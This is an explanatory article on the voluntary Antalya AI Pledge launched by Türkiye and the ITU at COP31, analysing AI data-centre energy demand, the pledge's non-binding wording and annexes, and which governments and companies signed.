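# The Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge of the COP31 climate summit

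## What Türkiye released, and why a climate summit took up AI

The Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge is a voluntary declaration on artificial intelligence and climate change. The government of Türkiye released it in October 2026, shortly before hosting that year's UN climate summit, COP31, in Antalya. The government invited countries, companies and other organisations to sign. Signatories declare support for cleaner power for AI, responsible design and purchasing, better measurement of AI's environmental impact, and more help for AI that serves climate action.

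The pledge is undated, so its exact release date is uncertain. The earliest dated notice appears to be *Antalya AI Pledge Must Turn Climate Ambition into Accountability* (WRI, 2026), a statement issued on 27 October by the World Resources Institute, a research organisation in Washington. Two days later, *Voluntary pledge to harness AI to advance climate action* (Wright, 2026) reported that the pledge was open for signature. It was probably released on 27 October or just before.

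The formal launch followed on 16 November, at the start of the summit's second week. Türkiye and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) launched the pledge at a ministerial meeting, according to allAfrica's *COP31 Enters Decisive Week As Climate Talks Face Political Test* (2026), a UN News report. The ITU is the UN agency for digital technologies, which has 194 member states and sets technical standards. Mehmet Fatih Kacır, Türkiye's industry and technology minister, announced that the pledge had 80 endorsements, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Antalya Yapay Zeka Taahhüdü'ne 80 destek beyanı, 271 somut taahhüt* (2026).

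### Two tracks at one summit

COP stands for Conference of the Parties. The Parties are the states, plus the European Union, that have joined the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the 1992 treaty under which governments negotiate about the climate. They meet every year, and one government presides as the COP Presidency. Companies, cities, investors, universities and campaign groups also attend. The UN calls them non-Party stakeholders, and they have no say in adopting decisions.

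Türkiye and Australia had both wanted to host COP31, and they ended up with an unusual division of the work. Murat Kurum, Türkiye's environment minister, was President of the COP, while Chris Bowen, Australia's climate and energy minister, was President of Negotiations. A written agreement, the Türkiye–Australia Partnership Modalities, governed the arrangement, according to coverage of the two men's joint letter of 20 May by IISD, a research institute that follows UN talks. Kurum said in April that the two sides coordinated closely and took decisions in full cooperation, according to News Times' *COP31 in Antalya to usher in new era of climate cooperation* (2026). In practice, Australia led the work on the texts that Parties negotiate. Türkiye chaired the closing session and put together the action agenda, the set of voluntary initiatives that a Presidency gathers around a COP. The AI pledge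 is this kind of initiative.

In a letter to the Parties in mid-2026, the COP31 Presidency (2026) presented the action agenda as a complement to the negotiations, a way of "mobilizing voluntary initiatives, partnerships and coalitions". The practical differences between the two tracks are large:

- **Who has to agree.** Parties adopt a negotiated decision by consensus, meaning that none of them formally objects, so a small group can stop a text that most of the room would accept. A pledge needs only the agreement of each signatory. A government that dislikes it can stay away but cannot block it.
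- **Whom it covers.** A negotiated decision stands as an act of all the Parties, and with it they can give instructions to the UN's climate bodies. (Most COP decisions still do not create legal duties in the way a treaty does.) A pledge covers its signatories and nobody else.
- **What happens on failure.** When Parties cannot finish an agenda item, Rule 16 of the UNFCCC's draft rules of procedure normally carries it over to the next session. A pledge that attracts few signatures has no such afterlife.

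Signatories to the COP31 Presidency's *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge* affirm that its objectives are "voluntary and non-prescriptive" and "create no new obligations". They also affirm that they will implement the objectives in line with national circumstances and law.

The pledge already had its first signatures by the morning of 16 November. Late that day, Australia circulated a first draft of the summit's "cover decision", the text meant to capture its main political messages, while countries were still arguing over whether to have one. Around 80 countries signed up to another voluntary initiative, a target of meeting 35% of final energy use with electricity by 2035, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026).

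### Why AI needs so much electricity and water

A data centre is a building or group of buildings full of computers that store and process data for users elsewhere. AI companies use data centres to train their models, which means repeatedly adjusting them using very large amounts of data, and then to run the finished models for users. Servers use about 60% of a data centre's electricity, and storage and networking equipment use around 5% each, according to Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*. Cooling uses much of the rest.

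AI makes these buildings denser and hotter. In the summary of its 2026 report *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, estimates that by 2027 one advanced server rack, about the size of a large refrigerator, could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, and operators have to remove as much heat from each rack as 30 gas boilers would give off. Many cooling systems do this by evaporating water, and many of the power stations that supply the electricity also need cooling water, so discussions of AI's footprint tend to treat electricity and water together.

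The pledge cites the IEA report for one number, a 50% rise in electricity use by AI-focused data centres in 2025. It gives no total, so the percentage is hard to interpret. The IEA puts the consumption of all data centres at 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, a billion kilowatt-hours each) in 2025, up 17% on the year before. The world used 28,600 TWh of electricity that year, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, so data centres accounted for about 1.7% of it.

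The IEA's summary gives no total for AI-focused centres alone, but its projections allow a rough estimate. The agency expects these centres' consumption to triple by 2030, while total data-centre use roughly doubles to 950 TWh. *Key questions on energy and AI*, an IEA slide presentation (Kauf, 2026), adds that conventional data centres will grow by 40% over the same period. Together, these figures imply that AI-focused centres used roughly 170 TWh in 2025. Because the IEA has rounded the tripling, the true value could be 20 TWh higher or lower.

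| | Use in 2025 (TWh) | Growth in 2025 | Projected use in 2030 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data centres | 485 | 17% | 950 |
| AI-focused data centres | about 170 (derived) | 50% | about 510 (derived) |
| Conventional data centres | about 315 (derived) | about 5% (derived) | about 440 (derived) |
| All electricity use worldwide | 28,600 | 3% | – |

On this estimate, the 50% rise in the pledge applies to only about 0.6% of the world's electricity. But AI-focused centres would still account for most of the growth in data-centre demand in 2025, perhaps 55 of 70 additional TWh, and by 2030 they would use more than half of all data-centre electricity.

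The growth comes despite rapid gains in efficiency. The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres consume today. But people are also using AI more, and for tasks that need more energy. Generating video, working through long chains of reasoning or running an agent (a system that carries out a task in many steps) can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer. Demand in 2030 depends on the relative pace of these trends, all of which the IEA treats as uncertain.

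Shortages of grid connections, gas turbines, transformers and memory chips limit the near-term projection more than money does. Five technology companies now spend more on capital projects, largely data centres, than the world invests in producing oil and natural gas. The agency thinks growth could be higher after 2030 if suppliers resolve the shortages.

Three days after the pledge's launch, the IEA published its *World Energy Outlook 2026*, which expects data centres to use roughly 1,000 TWh a year by 2030 under its Stated Policies Scenario (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). That is slightly more than the 950 TWh in the earlier report, but both forecast that demand will roughly double. The agency also expects the sector's carbon dioxide emissions to rise by 70% by 2030 (Kitson, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, 2026).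 Emissions grow more slowly than electricity use because some of the new supply is clean, but gas in the United States and coal in China will still provide much of the power.

Data centres would use a modest share of the world's electricity in 2030, about 3%, and the IEA's earlier report projected that they would produce about 2% of the power sector's emissions in 2035, or around 350 million tonnes. The speed and concentration of their growth are stronger reasons for a climate summit to be concerned. Data-centre demand grew almost six times as fast as overall electricity demand in 2025, and it is concentrated in a few places. In the United States, data centres could account for almost half of the growth in electricity demand, Down To Earth reported. At the launch, ITU's deputy head, Tomas Lamanauskas, said that some technology companies' emissions had already risen by 50% in recent years.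 Supporters of the pledge also want to raise AI at a COP because they expect it to help cut emissions and prepare for extreme weather.

### How AI reached the Presidency's agenda

The UN climate process had taken up AI before 2026. At COP28 in Dubai in 2023, Parties adopted two decisions with passages on an AI for Climate Action initiative under the Technology Mechanism, the UNFCCC's arrangement for helping developing countries obtain climate technology. The Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge refers to both decisions and to the Declaration on Green Digital Action, which the COP29 Presidency launched in Baku on 16 November 2024, two years to the day before the pledge's launch in Antalya.

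AI appears to have become prominent in Türkiye's own plans for COP31 only at a late stage. Ağırbaş, a member of the Turkish COP31 team, told Daily Sabah before the summit that AI and digital transformation would increasingly become part of climate action. But Kurum's priorities in the joint letter of 20 May were the energy transition, the circular economy, cities, farming, industry, finance and vulnerable regions. A few weeks later, at the UNFCCC's mid-year session in Bonn, the Presidency launched its action agenda with ten priority themes, including electrification, zero waste, oceans and health, but not AI. Technology appears only as a "cross-cutting" condition for all ten, alongside finance and capacity building.

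The pledge probably grew out of that technology heading between the summer and late October. It was also linked to electrification, which Türkiye promoted as a main theme of the summit. A government that wants homes, vehicles and factories to run on electricity has reason to care about a new industry competing for the same clean power. At the launch, Kurum called both for industry to electrify and for AI's growth to be powered responsibly.

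ITU's part in the drafting is harder to establish. ITU announced the launch jointly with the Presidency and hosts the form for organisations to sign, but it did not name the people who wrote the text (ITU, 2026). Several details suggest a substantial role. Signatories invite cooperation on follow-up through Green Digital Action, an initiative that ITU convenes. ITU had announced an AI Climate Institute under the same initiative at COP30 the year before, according to its *COP30 Announcement*. Two of the three documents cited in the pledge for standards on the environmental sustainability of AI are also ITU's. This evidence is circumstantial, however, because ITU describes its 2026 guidelines as the first international ones for measuring AI's full environmental footprint, and drafters in Ankara might well have chosen them without prompting from ITU.

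### How the negotiations ended

COP31, the longest COP in history, closed on 22 November, two days late, without agreement on its cover decision, the "Antalya pact". Chatterjee and Kung (2026) reported in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* that parties did adopt many separate items, including seven decisions on technology. Carbon Brief's long review of the negotiations has no heading for AI, although one of the technology decisions could still mention AI.

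Accounts differ on how many countries opposed the pact. Eco-Business' *COP31 falls short, and not just on fossil fuels* puts the number at around 90, including the bloc of Least Developed Countries. That is possible, since the EU's 27 members and the more than 40 countries in the bloc would make up most of it. But Carbon Brief names only the EU, the UK and "several climate-vulnerable nations", and Chatterjee and Kung write that many developing countries were willing to adopt the text despite its weaknesses. Parties adopt decisions by consensus and took no vote on the pact, so there is no official tally to confirm the figure.

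The reasons for the collapse are also contested. The EU, Panama and some island states blamed the missing reference to fossil fuels, while the African Group and many other developing countries blamed rich countries' unpaid promises of finance, according to The COP Observatory's *Who gets to explain a failure?* (2026). The collapse did not formally affect the AI pledge, which did not depend on consensus.

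## What the text asks of a signatory

The pledge consists of a preamble, four actions, a paragraph on follow-up, and annexes with boxes to tick. Governments, businesses, investors, universities, cities and campaign groups all sign the same main text, and only the annexes differ by type of signatory.

It helps to separate three notions that coverage of the pledge can easily blur:

- A **shared aim** is something every signatory supports by endorsing the main text, such as cleaner power for data centres.
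- An **annex commitment** is an extra item that one signatory selects from a list. It applies to that signatory alone.
- A **legal obligation** is a duty that someone owes under law, so that failing to perform it is a breach with legal consequences.

The pledge contains many shared aims and a menu of annex commitments, but no legal obligations.

Organisations that signed in October probably endorsed the same words as those that signed at the launch. WRI's statement of 27 October links to the same web address where the Presidency hosted the text on 16 November. The Presidency could have replaced the file between those dates, but WRI's description fits the launch text: support for finance and infrastructure in developing countries, a first stocktake at COP32, and no commitment to involve communities in decisions about data centres. A substantial rewrite would also have meant going back to the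 early signatories, though small edits remain possible.

### The preamble and its disclaimer

Signatories begin by recognising that AI already helps to cut emissions and prepare for climate impacts. The pledge then mentions AI's growing demand for electricity, computing infrastructure, water, land and critical materials, in a paragraph that seems to contain a drafting error. It opens with "Noting that AI's growing demand" but has no verb to follow, so the statement is incomplete. Signatories also recognise that many developing countries lack the data, computing capacity, finance and skills to use AI for climate action, and that common methods for measuring progress still need work.

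The preamble refers to earlier UN work. Besides the COP decisions and the Baku declaration, the COP31 Presidency lists the Belém Technology Implementation Programme from COP30, a 2025 resolution of the UN Environment Assembly on the environmental sustainability of AI, UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, and an ITU resolution on climate change. These references may help people interpret the pledge, but they do not commit a company to follow any of the documents.

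The preamble ends, just before the actions, by stating that the objectives are voluntary and create no new obligations. The word "non-prescriptive" leaves each signatory free to decide whether to act and how. The pledge also defers to national law, including rules "on data sharing and disclosure", so a company whose home country restricts the release of energy data can sign without challenging the restriction.

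The words about obligations largely settle the pledge's legal status. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a written agreement between states is a treaty if international law governs it, whatever its title. In a 1978 case between Greece and Türkiye over the Aegean seabed, the International Court of Justice examined whether a joint press communiqué had committed the two governments to go to court, and it looked mainly at the terms and the circumstances. So a document called a "pledge" could in principle bind governments that meant it to. Here the governments have stated that they do not mean to be bound, in a text that they share with companies and campaign groups. A state can also bind itself through a one-sided public declaration, but only if it intends to be bound.

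Being on the summit's action agenda does not add legal force either. The COP29 Presidency (2024) described its own declarations and pledges as "not part of the official negotiations".

The disclaimer covers only *new* obligations. Governments that have joined the Paris Agreement still have their duties under it, and companies already required by law to report their energy use must still do so. Many countries also prohibit misleading advertising, so a company that used its signature to sell an AI service as green, without acting on the pledge, might face a claim. That claim would rest on consumer law, though the pledge could serve as evidence of what the company had told its customers.

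### Four actions, each with examples

After the preamble, signatories declare a "shared ambition" to make AI part of the climate solution. They "commit" to stronger international cooperation and knowledge-sharing, and to four actions:

1. **Power and build AI infrastructure and hardware sustainably.** Examples include a larger share of zero- and low-emission energy (a phrase the main text leaves undefined), efficient cooling, better integration with the grid, and "appropriately allocating" infrastructure costs.
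2. **Design, manage or procure AI responsibly across its life cycle.** Signatories might apply recognised sustainability standards, for instance, or reuse and recycle hardware.
3. **Support assessment and reporting of AI's environmental impacts.** The examples are international cooperation on the capacity to measure these impacts, and the sharing of results and data.
4. **Strengthen financial support and technical infrastructure for AI for climate action.** This could mean money, computing capacity, data or training, particularly for developing countries.

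The pledge uses a strong verb, "commit", for its four general actions, but nearly all the specific measures are examples, introduced in each action by the words "for example by". A technology company could carry out the first action by installing better cooling, without buying any additional clean power, or by doing something that is not on the list.

The third action commits signatories to *support* assessment and reporting, not necessarily to do either themselves, so a company could fund research into measurement methods and keep its own electricity figures private. The second action uses the words "design, manage or procure", so a bank that only buys AI services can act through its purchasing rules.

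Some of this looseness is practical, because the same four actions have to suit an energy ministry, a cloud company and a campaign group with no data centre. But this does not explain why the text contains no quantities. None of the actions has a target, a baseline or a deadline.

ITU wrote in its launch announcement that signatories "commit to measurable actions aligned with internationally recognized standards", which is more than the main text supports. Using such standards is one of the examples, so a signatory can leave it out, and the four actions don't specify what to measure. A signatory could set its own number in a later plan, but it would then be measuring itself against that plan rather than the pledge.

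Voluntary pledges can be more exact than this. Signatories of a pledge launched two years earlier committed to deploy 1,500 gigawatts of energy storage and to develop or modernise 25 million kilometres of grid by 2030, according to the Global Renewables Alliance's *COP29 Global Energy Storage and Grids Pledge*. More than 170 governments and organisations signed. These targets are collective, so they do not show whether any one signatory did its share, but anyone with the data will be able to check in 2030 whether the signatories met them. Nobody can check "increasing the share" of clean power for AI in this way, because the Antalya text does not specify the size of the increase or a baseline year.

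One defence of the open wording is that methods for measuring AI's footprint are immature, as signatories acknowledge in the preamble. This has some force where AI shares servers with other software, because operators have to decide how much of the electricity to attribute to it. It is weaker for data centres as a whole, since their operators know from their bills how much electricity they buy. The stronger defence is probably that governments with very different power systems can more easily sign a looser text.

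### What happens after signing

In the follow-up paragraph, signatories commit "to move from recognition of priorities to implementation". As a first step, they identify the voluntary commitments they have selected from the annex for their type of organisation. They also invite cooperation through Green Digital Action to review and "showcase" progress, with help from the UNFCCC's technology bodies and events such as the AI Summits.

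Signatories are invited to take stock of collective progress at each COP from COP32 until 2030. This is the only timetable in the main text, and it sets no deadlines for results. Because the reviews cover collective progress, a signatory could take part without reporting separately on its own performance.

It is unclear whether a signatory has to select anything from an annex. The sentence "we identify our selected voluntary commitments" reads as though every signatory will, but ITU says in its announcement that signatories "can identify additional practical commitments". On ITU's wording, an organisation could endorse the main text without selecting any.

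The early totals do not resolve this. Anadolu Ajansı reported that Türkiye's industry minister announced 271 "concrete commitments" alongside the 80 endorsements at the launch. That averages about 3.4 commitments per endorsement, but some signatories may have selected many and others none. It would also be a mistake to add the two figures to get 351 pledges, or to read 271 as the number of participants.

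New signatories can join until COP32, at the end of 2027, according to *COP31 AI pledge draws little support from US tech giants* (2026). ITU's *Green Digital Action* page invites endorsements from governments and from organisations in business, civil society, academia and research. A government that signs in the final weeks would have almost nothing to present at the first stocktake. The text makes no allowance for late signatories, but none is needed because it sets no deadlines for action.

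### The annex for governments

Annex A is titled "Additional Voluntary Commitments of Parties", but the sentence that introduces the items is weaker than the title. In it, governments express only an interest in the items they select, which they aim to work gradually into their national policies, laws, purchasing requirements and frameworks, "as appropriate on a voluntary basis".

So a government that ticks a box is indicating an interest and a direction, not promising to complete the item. Any Annex A selections included in the figure of 271 are "concrete commitments" only in this limited sense.

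The annex groups its items under headings, the first three of which are measurement, transparency and accountability (A), sustainable infrastructure and circularity (B), and capacity building and skills (C). The table lists items A1 to C1 with the kind of evidence an outsider might reasonably look for. The pledge itself specifies no evidence.

| Item | What the government would do | Possible evidence |
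|---|---|---|
| A1 | Progressively *request* that AI providers disclose data on energy and environmental impact, using recognised standards | A published request or questionnaire |
| A2 | *Begin* to compile and publish an inventory of the energy use and greenhouse gas emissions of information and communication technology, with the goal of including AI | A published inventory |
| B1 | Progressively *require* AI infrastructure to operate on zero- and low-emission energy | A law, regulation or permit condition |
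| B2 | Progressively *adopt* sustainability and circularity guidelines, or purchasing requirements, for data centres and AI hardware | Published guidelines or tender rules |
| C1 | Progressively *train* people in the skills to develop sustainable AI solutions and use them effectively | Courses and numbers of people trained |

B1 has the strongest verb, because a government that selects it intends to eventually compel operators to act. Under A1, a government only has to ask AI providers for data, and it would have done what A1 describes even if every provider refused.

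A2 may be the easiest item to check, because a government either publishes an inventory or does not. The word "begin" suggests an early start, though the text sets no date. However, the inventory could leave out AI for years, because national AI data is only a goal for later. B2 lets a signatory choose between guidelines and purchasing requirements. Guidelines might be purely advisory, while purchasing requirements would at least affect companies that want to sell to the state.

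Signatories can choose from more than these five items. ITU gives green data-centre requirements, AI skills and computing capacity as examples. The first two correspond to headings B and C, but none of the items from A1 to C1 concerns computing capacity. Companies and other non-Party stakeholders have their own annex, which makes sense because a company cannot pass a law or compile a national inventory.

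Türkiye's domestic plans are much more specific than B1. Under its 2030 AI action plan, Türkiye aims to have at least 1 gigawatt of data-centre capacity by 2030 and to meet at least 60% of the electricity used from low-carbon sources, through long-term power purchase agreements. Kacır presented both goals in the speech in which he announced the commitments to the pledge. A 60% minimum leaves room for a lot of fossil power, but someone could check in 2030 whether Türkiye had met the goals. B1 has no percentage, so it is unclear whether a government that selects it intends to require clean power for all of an operator's electricity or only part of it.

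The European Commission also combined a common core with optional extras in the AI Pact, a set of voluntary pledges for companies preparing for the EU's AI Act. Companies commit to at least three core actions: adopting an AI governance strategy, mapping the systems that the law is likely to class as high-risk, and promoting AI literacy among staff. More than half of them pledged additional measures. The Pact's core actions are fairly definite tasks, and the Commission links the additional measures to duties in the Act. The Antalya pledge has a very general core and makes the more definite tasks optional, with no accompanying law to turn them into duties.

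### How the qualifying phrases work

The effect of the pledge's wording is easier to see if one starts with a strict promise and adds the qualifications one at a time. Suppose that a government had signed this invented sentence:

*We will require all AI data centres in our country to run entirely on zero- and low-emission energy by 2030.*

This commitment could still be voluntary and legally unenforceable, but it would be easy to tell whether the government had kept it. If there was no such requirement at the end of 2030, the government would have failed.

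B1 uses the word "progressively" instead of "by 2030", so a government has to move in the right direction, but at no particular speed. A modest rule in 2029 would count as progress, and perhaps a consultation on a rule would too. The word still has some meaning, because a government that repealed its only clean-power requirement would be moving backwards.

"Progressively" can require more than this. Under the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, states must take steps towards "achieving progressively" the rights it lists. In 1990 the UN committee that monitors the covenant interpreted this as an obligation to move "as expeditiously and effectively as possible". The committee could give the word a more definite meaning because the covenant was legally binding and the committee was responsible for reviewing states' reports. The Antalya pledge imposes no legal duty,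 and its main text does not establish a committee to interpret it.

The introduction to Annex A also includes the phrase "as appropriate", which lets the government decide which of its policies or laws, if any, should include the requirement. It might conclude that a strategy document is a more appropriate place than a statute. The text sets no test of what is appropriate and names nobody else to decide.

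**"National circumstances"** can justify doing less or acting differently. A country with abundant hydropower could require clean electricity quickly, while one with frequent blackouts might reasonably put the reliability of its hospitals first. The phrase is common in UN climate agreements, for good reason. But the Paris Agreement also imposes some firm procedural duties. Every Party must prepare and communicate a national climate plan, whatever its circumstances, though it has wide discretion over the content. In the Antalya pledge, national circumstances can affect everything a government does, including whether it acts on a particular item. The phrase also fits companies awkwardly, since a multinational operates in many countries and could choose among their circumstances.

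Finally, the main text introduces the requirement for clean power with **"for example by"**. A government that endorses only the main text has therefore promised to power and build AI infrastructure sustainably, but not necessarily by requiring clean power. Item B1 leaves those words out, so a government that ticks it has at least singled out the requirement.

Together, these phrases let the signatory decide what to do, how fast to do it, where to put it in national policy and which circumstances excuse a delay. Diplomats use all of them routinely, and each is defensible on its own.

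### Two invented governments

The governments of two hypothetical countries, Arvenia and Belmark, endorse the pledge in November 2026. Arvenia selects only C1, on training, and Belmark selects A1, on disclosure, and B1, on clean power.

Arvenia and Belmark have endorsed the same four actions. Arvenia has therefore declared support for cleaner power and better reporting, even though it ticked neither box. Belmark has likewise declared support for helping developing countries to use AI. The annexes add priorities to the shared aims without replacing them.

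| | Arvenia | Belmark |
|---|---|---|
| Shared aims | All four actions | All four actions |
| Annex commitments | Train people in AI-related skills (C1) | Request disclosure from AI providers (A1) and require clean power (B1) |
| Deadline for results | None | None |
| First review | COP32, by invitation | COP32, by invitation |
| A small step that would fit the wording | One course for officials | A letter to AI providers, and a clean-power rule for new sites |
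| Conduct that would contradict it | Abandoning training altogether | Dropping the request, or repealing the rule |
| Legal penalty under the pledge | None | None |

Suppose that in 2028 Arvenia trains 40 officials to use AI for flood forecasting and approves three data centres that will run on gas. The training could plausibly count as carrying out C1. Using gas conflicts with the spirit of the first action, but Arvenia could reply that the data centres have efficient cooling, which that action lists as an example. Critics could fairly call this a poor record, but they would struggle to find a sentence in the pledge that Arvenia had broken.

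In 2027, Belmark asks ten AI providers for their energy data, and two reply. The public learns little, but Belmark has begun to carry out A1 by making the request. Under B1, it then adopts a rule that new AI data centres must get 30% of their electricity from zero- and low-emission sources from 2029, with existing sites exempt. This also fits the wording, because the government has started to require clean power and can present the 30% as a first stage.

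If Belmark had no rule by the end of 2030, observers could reasonably say that it had not followed through on B1. But 2030 is the last year of the stocktakes, not a deadline for B1, and Belmark could answer that it was still preparing the rule and that its grid had been short of power. It would fail more clearly if it announced that it no longer intended to require clean power. Even then, the main text has no procedure for investigating Belmark, penalising it or removing its name from the list of signatories.

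Belmark's 30% rule, by contrast, would legally bind data-centre operators in Belmark once it became national law, and the country's regulators and courts could enforce it. The operators' duty would arise under Belmark's own law, and a later government could repeal the rule without breaching any legal obligation under the pledge.

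## Who signed and who stayed away

Nine countries endorsed the pledge around the time of its launch, along with about 80 companies, research institutes, campaign groups and other organisations. South Korea was the only large user of AI among these countries. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing group, was the only big technology company to sign. The United States and China did not sign, and neither did the large American companies that dominate the industry.

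### Counting the endorsements

Reports differ on the number of endorsements at launch. Anadolu Ajansı and the UN News report on allAfrica both give the minister's figures from the morning of 16 November, which were 80 endorsements and 271 annex commitments. *COP31 AI pledge draws little support from US tech giants*, published the next evening by the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24, gives 90 endorsements at launch, nine of them from countries. The simplest explanation is that ten more signatures came in after the minister's count.

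The 271 commitments therefore belong with the 80 endorsements, and dividing them by 90 would understate the average.

Most of the commitments probably came from organisations, not governments. Even if all nine countries had signed by that morning and each had ticked ten boxes, twice as many as items A1 to C1 offer, they would account for only 90 of the 271 commitments. The other 71 signatories would have made the remaining 181, or about 2.5 each.

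The total may well have risen since. At the start of December, ITU was still inviting endorsements on its Green Digital Action page, which gave no running count. In its launch announcement, ITU (2026) described the signatories as an "initial coalition" of governments, companies, research institutions and civil society organisations, but it named none of them and linked to its endorsement page instead.

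### The governments

South Korea joined at the last moment. Its climate and science ministries were still negotiating with each other in the final days before the launch, according to *한국도 ‘AI 서약’ 동참키로… 국제사회에 의사 전달*, an article in the newspaper Segye Ilbo (김, 2026). They reportedly agreed to join on 12 November, and the government told Türkiye and ITU the next day.

The bdnews24 article describes the other eight countries only as small. If that is right, Japan, India, Britain, Germany and France had all stayed out.

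It is also unclear whether Türkiye, the host, was among the nine. It has more than 85 million people, so if it was, the description is imprecise. Its industry minister said at the launch that the country was ready to contribute to the effort, but that doesn't settle the question. Having written and released the pledge, the government may also have considered its own support too obvious to register.

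The South Korean article *‘전기 먹는 AI 하마’ 지구 달굴라… 美·中 빠진 기후서약 반쪽 출발* (김, 2026) called the launch a "half" start in its headline because the two largest AI powers, the United States and China, were missing. IEA figures for 2024 put the American share of the world's data-centre electricity consumption at about 45% and the Chinese share at about 25%, which leaves about 30% for all other countries. If those shares held in 2025, American and Chinese data centres used around 340 of the 485 TWh consumed worldwide.

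Around 80 countries at COP31 backed another voluntary initiative, the summit's electrification target, even though it sets a number and a date and so looks more demanding than the AI pledge. One likely reason the AI pledge drew less support is that governments had less time to prepare. Türkiye had been promoting electrification since at least the middle of the year, while the AI text seems to have reached most governments only in late October. AI also doesn't belong clearly to any one ministry, as South Korea found, and officials who work on data centres do not usually attend climate summits.

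### The American technology companies

Meta, Microsoft, Google and the chipmaker Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on the pledge, according to *COP31 AI pledge draws little support from US tech giants*. Amazon declined to comment but pointed to its new goal of cutting the carbon intensity of its electricity by 65% from 2019 levels by 2030, and to its existing commitment to reach net-zero carbon emissions by 2040.

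Amazon's 2030 target is more exact than anything in the pledge's main text because it has a quantity, a baseline and a deadline. But it covers carbon intensity, which is emissions per unit of electricity, so it does not limit Amazon's total emissions. If Amazon met the target exactly, each kilowatt-hour would produce 35% of the emissions it did in 2019. If Amazon also used three times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2019, the emissions from that electricity would be 3 × 0.35 = 1.05 times the 2019 level, or 5% higher.

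The break-even point is growth by a factor of about 2.9 over the eleven years, or roughly 10% a year. Electricity use by the world's data centres grew 17% in 2025. Amazon also uses electricity for its warehouses and offices, so its total use could grow more slowly than that of its data centres.

The American absence matters because of the size of the industry there. More than 400 hyperscale (very large) data centres in the United States emit roughly as much carbon dioxide as Denmark, according to a report released on the day of the launch and cited by bdnews24.

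"Big technology company" is a journalist's term with no fixed definition, though. The 90 endorsers include other private companies, so some smaller American firms may be among them.

### Possible reasons for staying away

None of the five companies gave the reporters a reason for not signing. The table separates what is on record from inference.

| Possible reason | Documented | Inference |
|---|---|---|
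| US withdrawal from the UN climate process | The US government missed the talks for a second year running | Companies kept away so as not to displease it |
| Companies' own targets | Amazon cited its targets when reporters asked about the pledge | Amazon and others prefer their own targets to a shared text |
| Exposure to disclosure | The pledge supports reporting of AI's environmental impacts | Companies feared pressure to publish more data |
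| Short time for signing | The text was open for about three weeks before the launch | Companies could not finish their internal reviews |

The US withdrawal from the UN climate process convincingly explains why the federal government did not sign. President Trump, who took the country out, has also championed the unrestrained growth of AI and the continued use of fossil fuels. The withdrawal is a less convincing explanation for companies, because businesses, cities and subnational governments can sign the pledge whatever their national government does. Still, a technology company that depends on Washington for contracts, permits or export licences has an obvious reason to avoid signing a UN-backed climate document.

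**Companies' own targets** do not conflict with the pledge. Amazon could have signed and presented its intensity target as its way of carrying out the first action, without changing anything else. But a company that has already published a numerical target gains little from endorsing a vaguer text, and it would join a yearly review at which others might ask about its total emissions. Some shareholders are already pressing companies such as Amazon about the environmental impact of data centres and local opposition to them.

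The fear of **disclosure** is the most speculative of the four. Signatories can keep their figures private, so the direct exposure is small. The indirect exposure could be larger, because campaigners could cite the pledge against a company that refused to publish data, and governments that select item A1 will ask AI providers for such data. There is no sign that any of the five companies had this in mind.

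The **time** between the release, around 27 October, and the launch was about 20 days. South Korea needed 16 of them. A large company might have needed as long to take the text through its lawyers and sustainability staff, but Alibaba signed in time, and the organisers had publicised the pledge for weeks.

This last explanation is also the easiest to test. ITU says it is talking to major technology companies and that signing will stay open until COP32. If the companies simply ran out of time, some of them should sign during 2027. If European and Asian companies join but American ones still don't, politics becomes the better explanation. For now, the most likely explanation is probably that signing offered these companies very little and carried some political risk at home.

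### The Paris coalition

An earlier initiative, the Coalition for Environmentally Sustainable AI, had more success with the industry. It began at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, and its stated purpose was to align AI hardware and software development with environmental considerations. Membership involved no binding or financial commitment, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Data center operators, suppliers and chip designers form coalition for sustainable AI*.

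The members of the Coalition for Sustainable AI included the chip designers Nvidia and AMD, the cloud providers IBM and OVHcloud, and the French AI company Mistral. Several data-centre operators, including Equinix, Data4, Telehouse and Verne, also joined. The coalition's *Members & Supporters* page also lists research institutes such as Inria in France and Mila in Canada, and investors such as Ardian.

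Some American technology companies do join voluntary statements on AI and the environment. This list includes Nvidia, AMD, IBM and Equinix, which joined three weeks after President Trump returned to office and ordered US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement. Nvidia joined in Paris but was absent in Antalya.

Several differences might explain this. The Paris coalition came out of an AI summit, which Nvidia had commercial reasons to attend, while the Antalya pledge came out of a UN climate conference that the US government was boycotting. Nvidia also earns most of its money by selling chips, so it can support better measurement of data centres without exposing as much of its own electricity use as Amazon or Microsoft would. The cloud providers that Data Center Dynamics names in the coalition do not include Amazon, Microsoft or Google, the three largest, so the companies with the most data centres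 may have been reluctant on both occasions.

The coalition's results are difficult to judge because there is little public evidence of what it has done since its launch. The French ecology ministry (2025) listed a roadmap for standards on AI's environmental impact among the initiatives announced alongside the coalition. More than 30 public and private partners had drawn up the roadmap, which set out guidelines for environmental assessment and areas where the main international standards bodies, including ITU, could cooperate. ITU published its guidelines for measuring AI's footprint in 2026. These may have come from the same work, but ITU does not credit the coalition in its Antalya announcement.

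The two initiatives also overlap, since the ministry's list included ITU's Green Digital Action. A company in the Paris coalition could therefore argue that it already takes part in related work, or it could sign the Antalya pledge with very little extra effort.

### What a count of signatures can show

The pledge was slow to attract endorsements. ITU's previous declaration on green digital action, at COP29, had the backing of over 1,000 governments, companies and other bodies, according to ITU's *Declaration on Green Digital Action strengthens digital tech’s commitment* (2024). TM Forum's *Telcos in spotlight as COP29 tackles tech’s climate impact* reported that Google and Alibaba took part in talks on that declaration, though this does not prove that either signed it.

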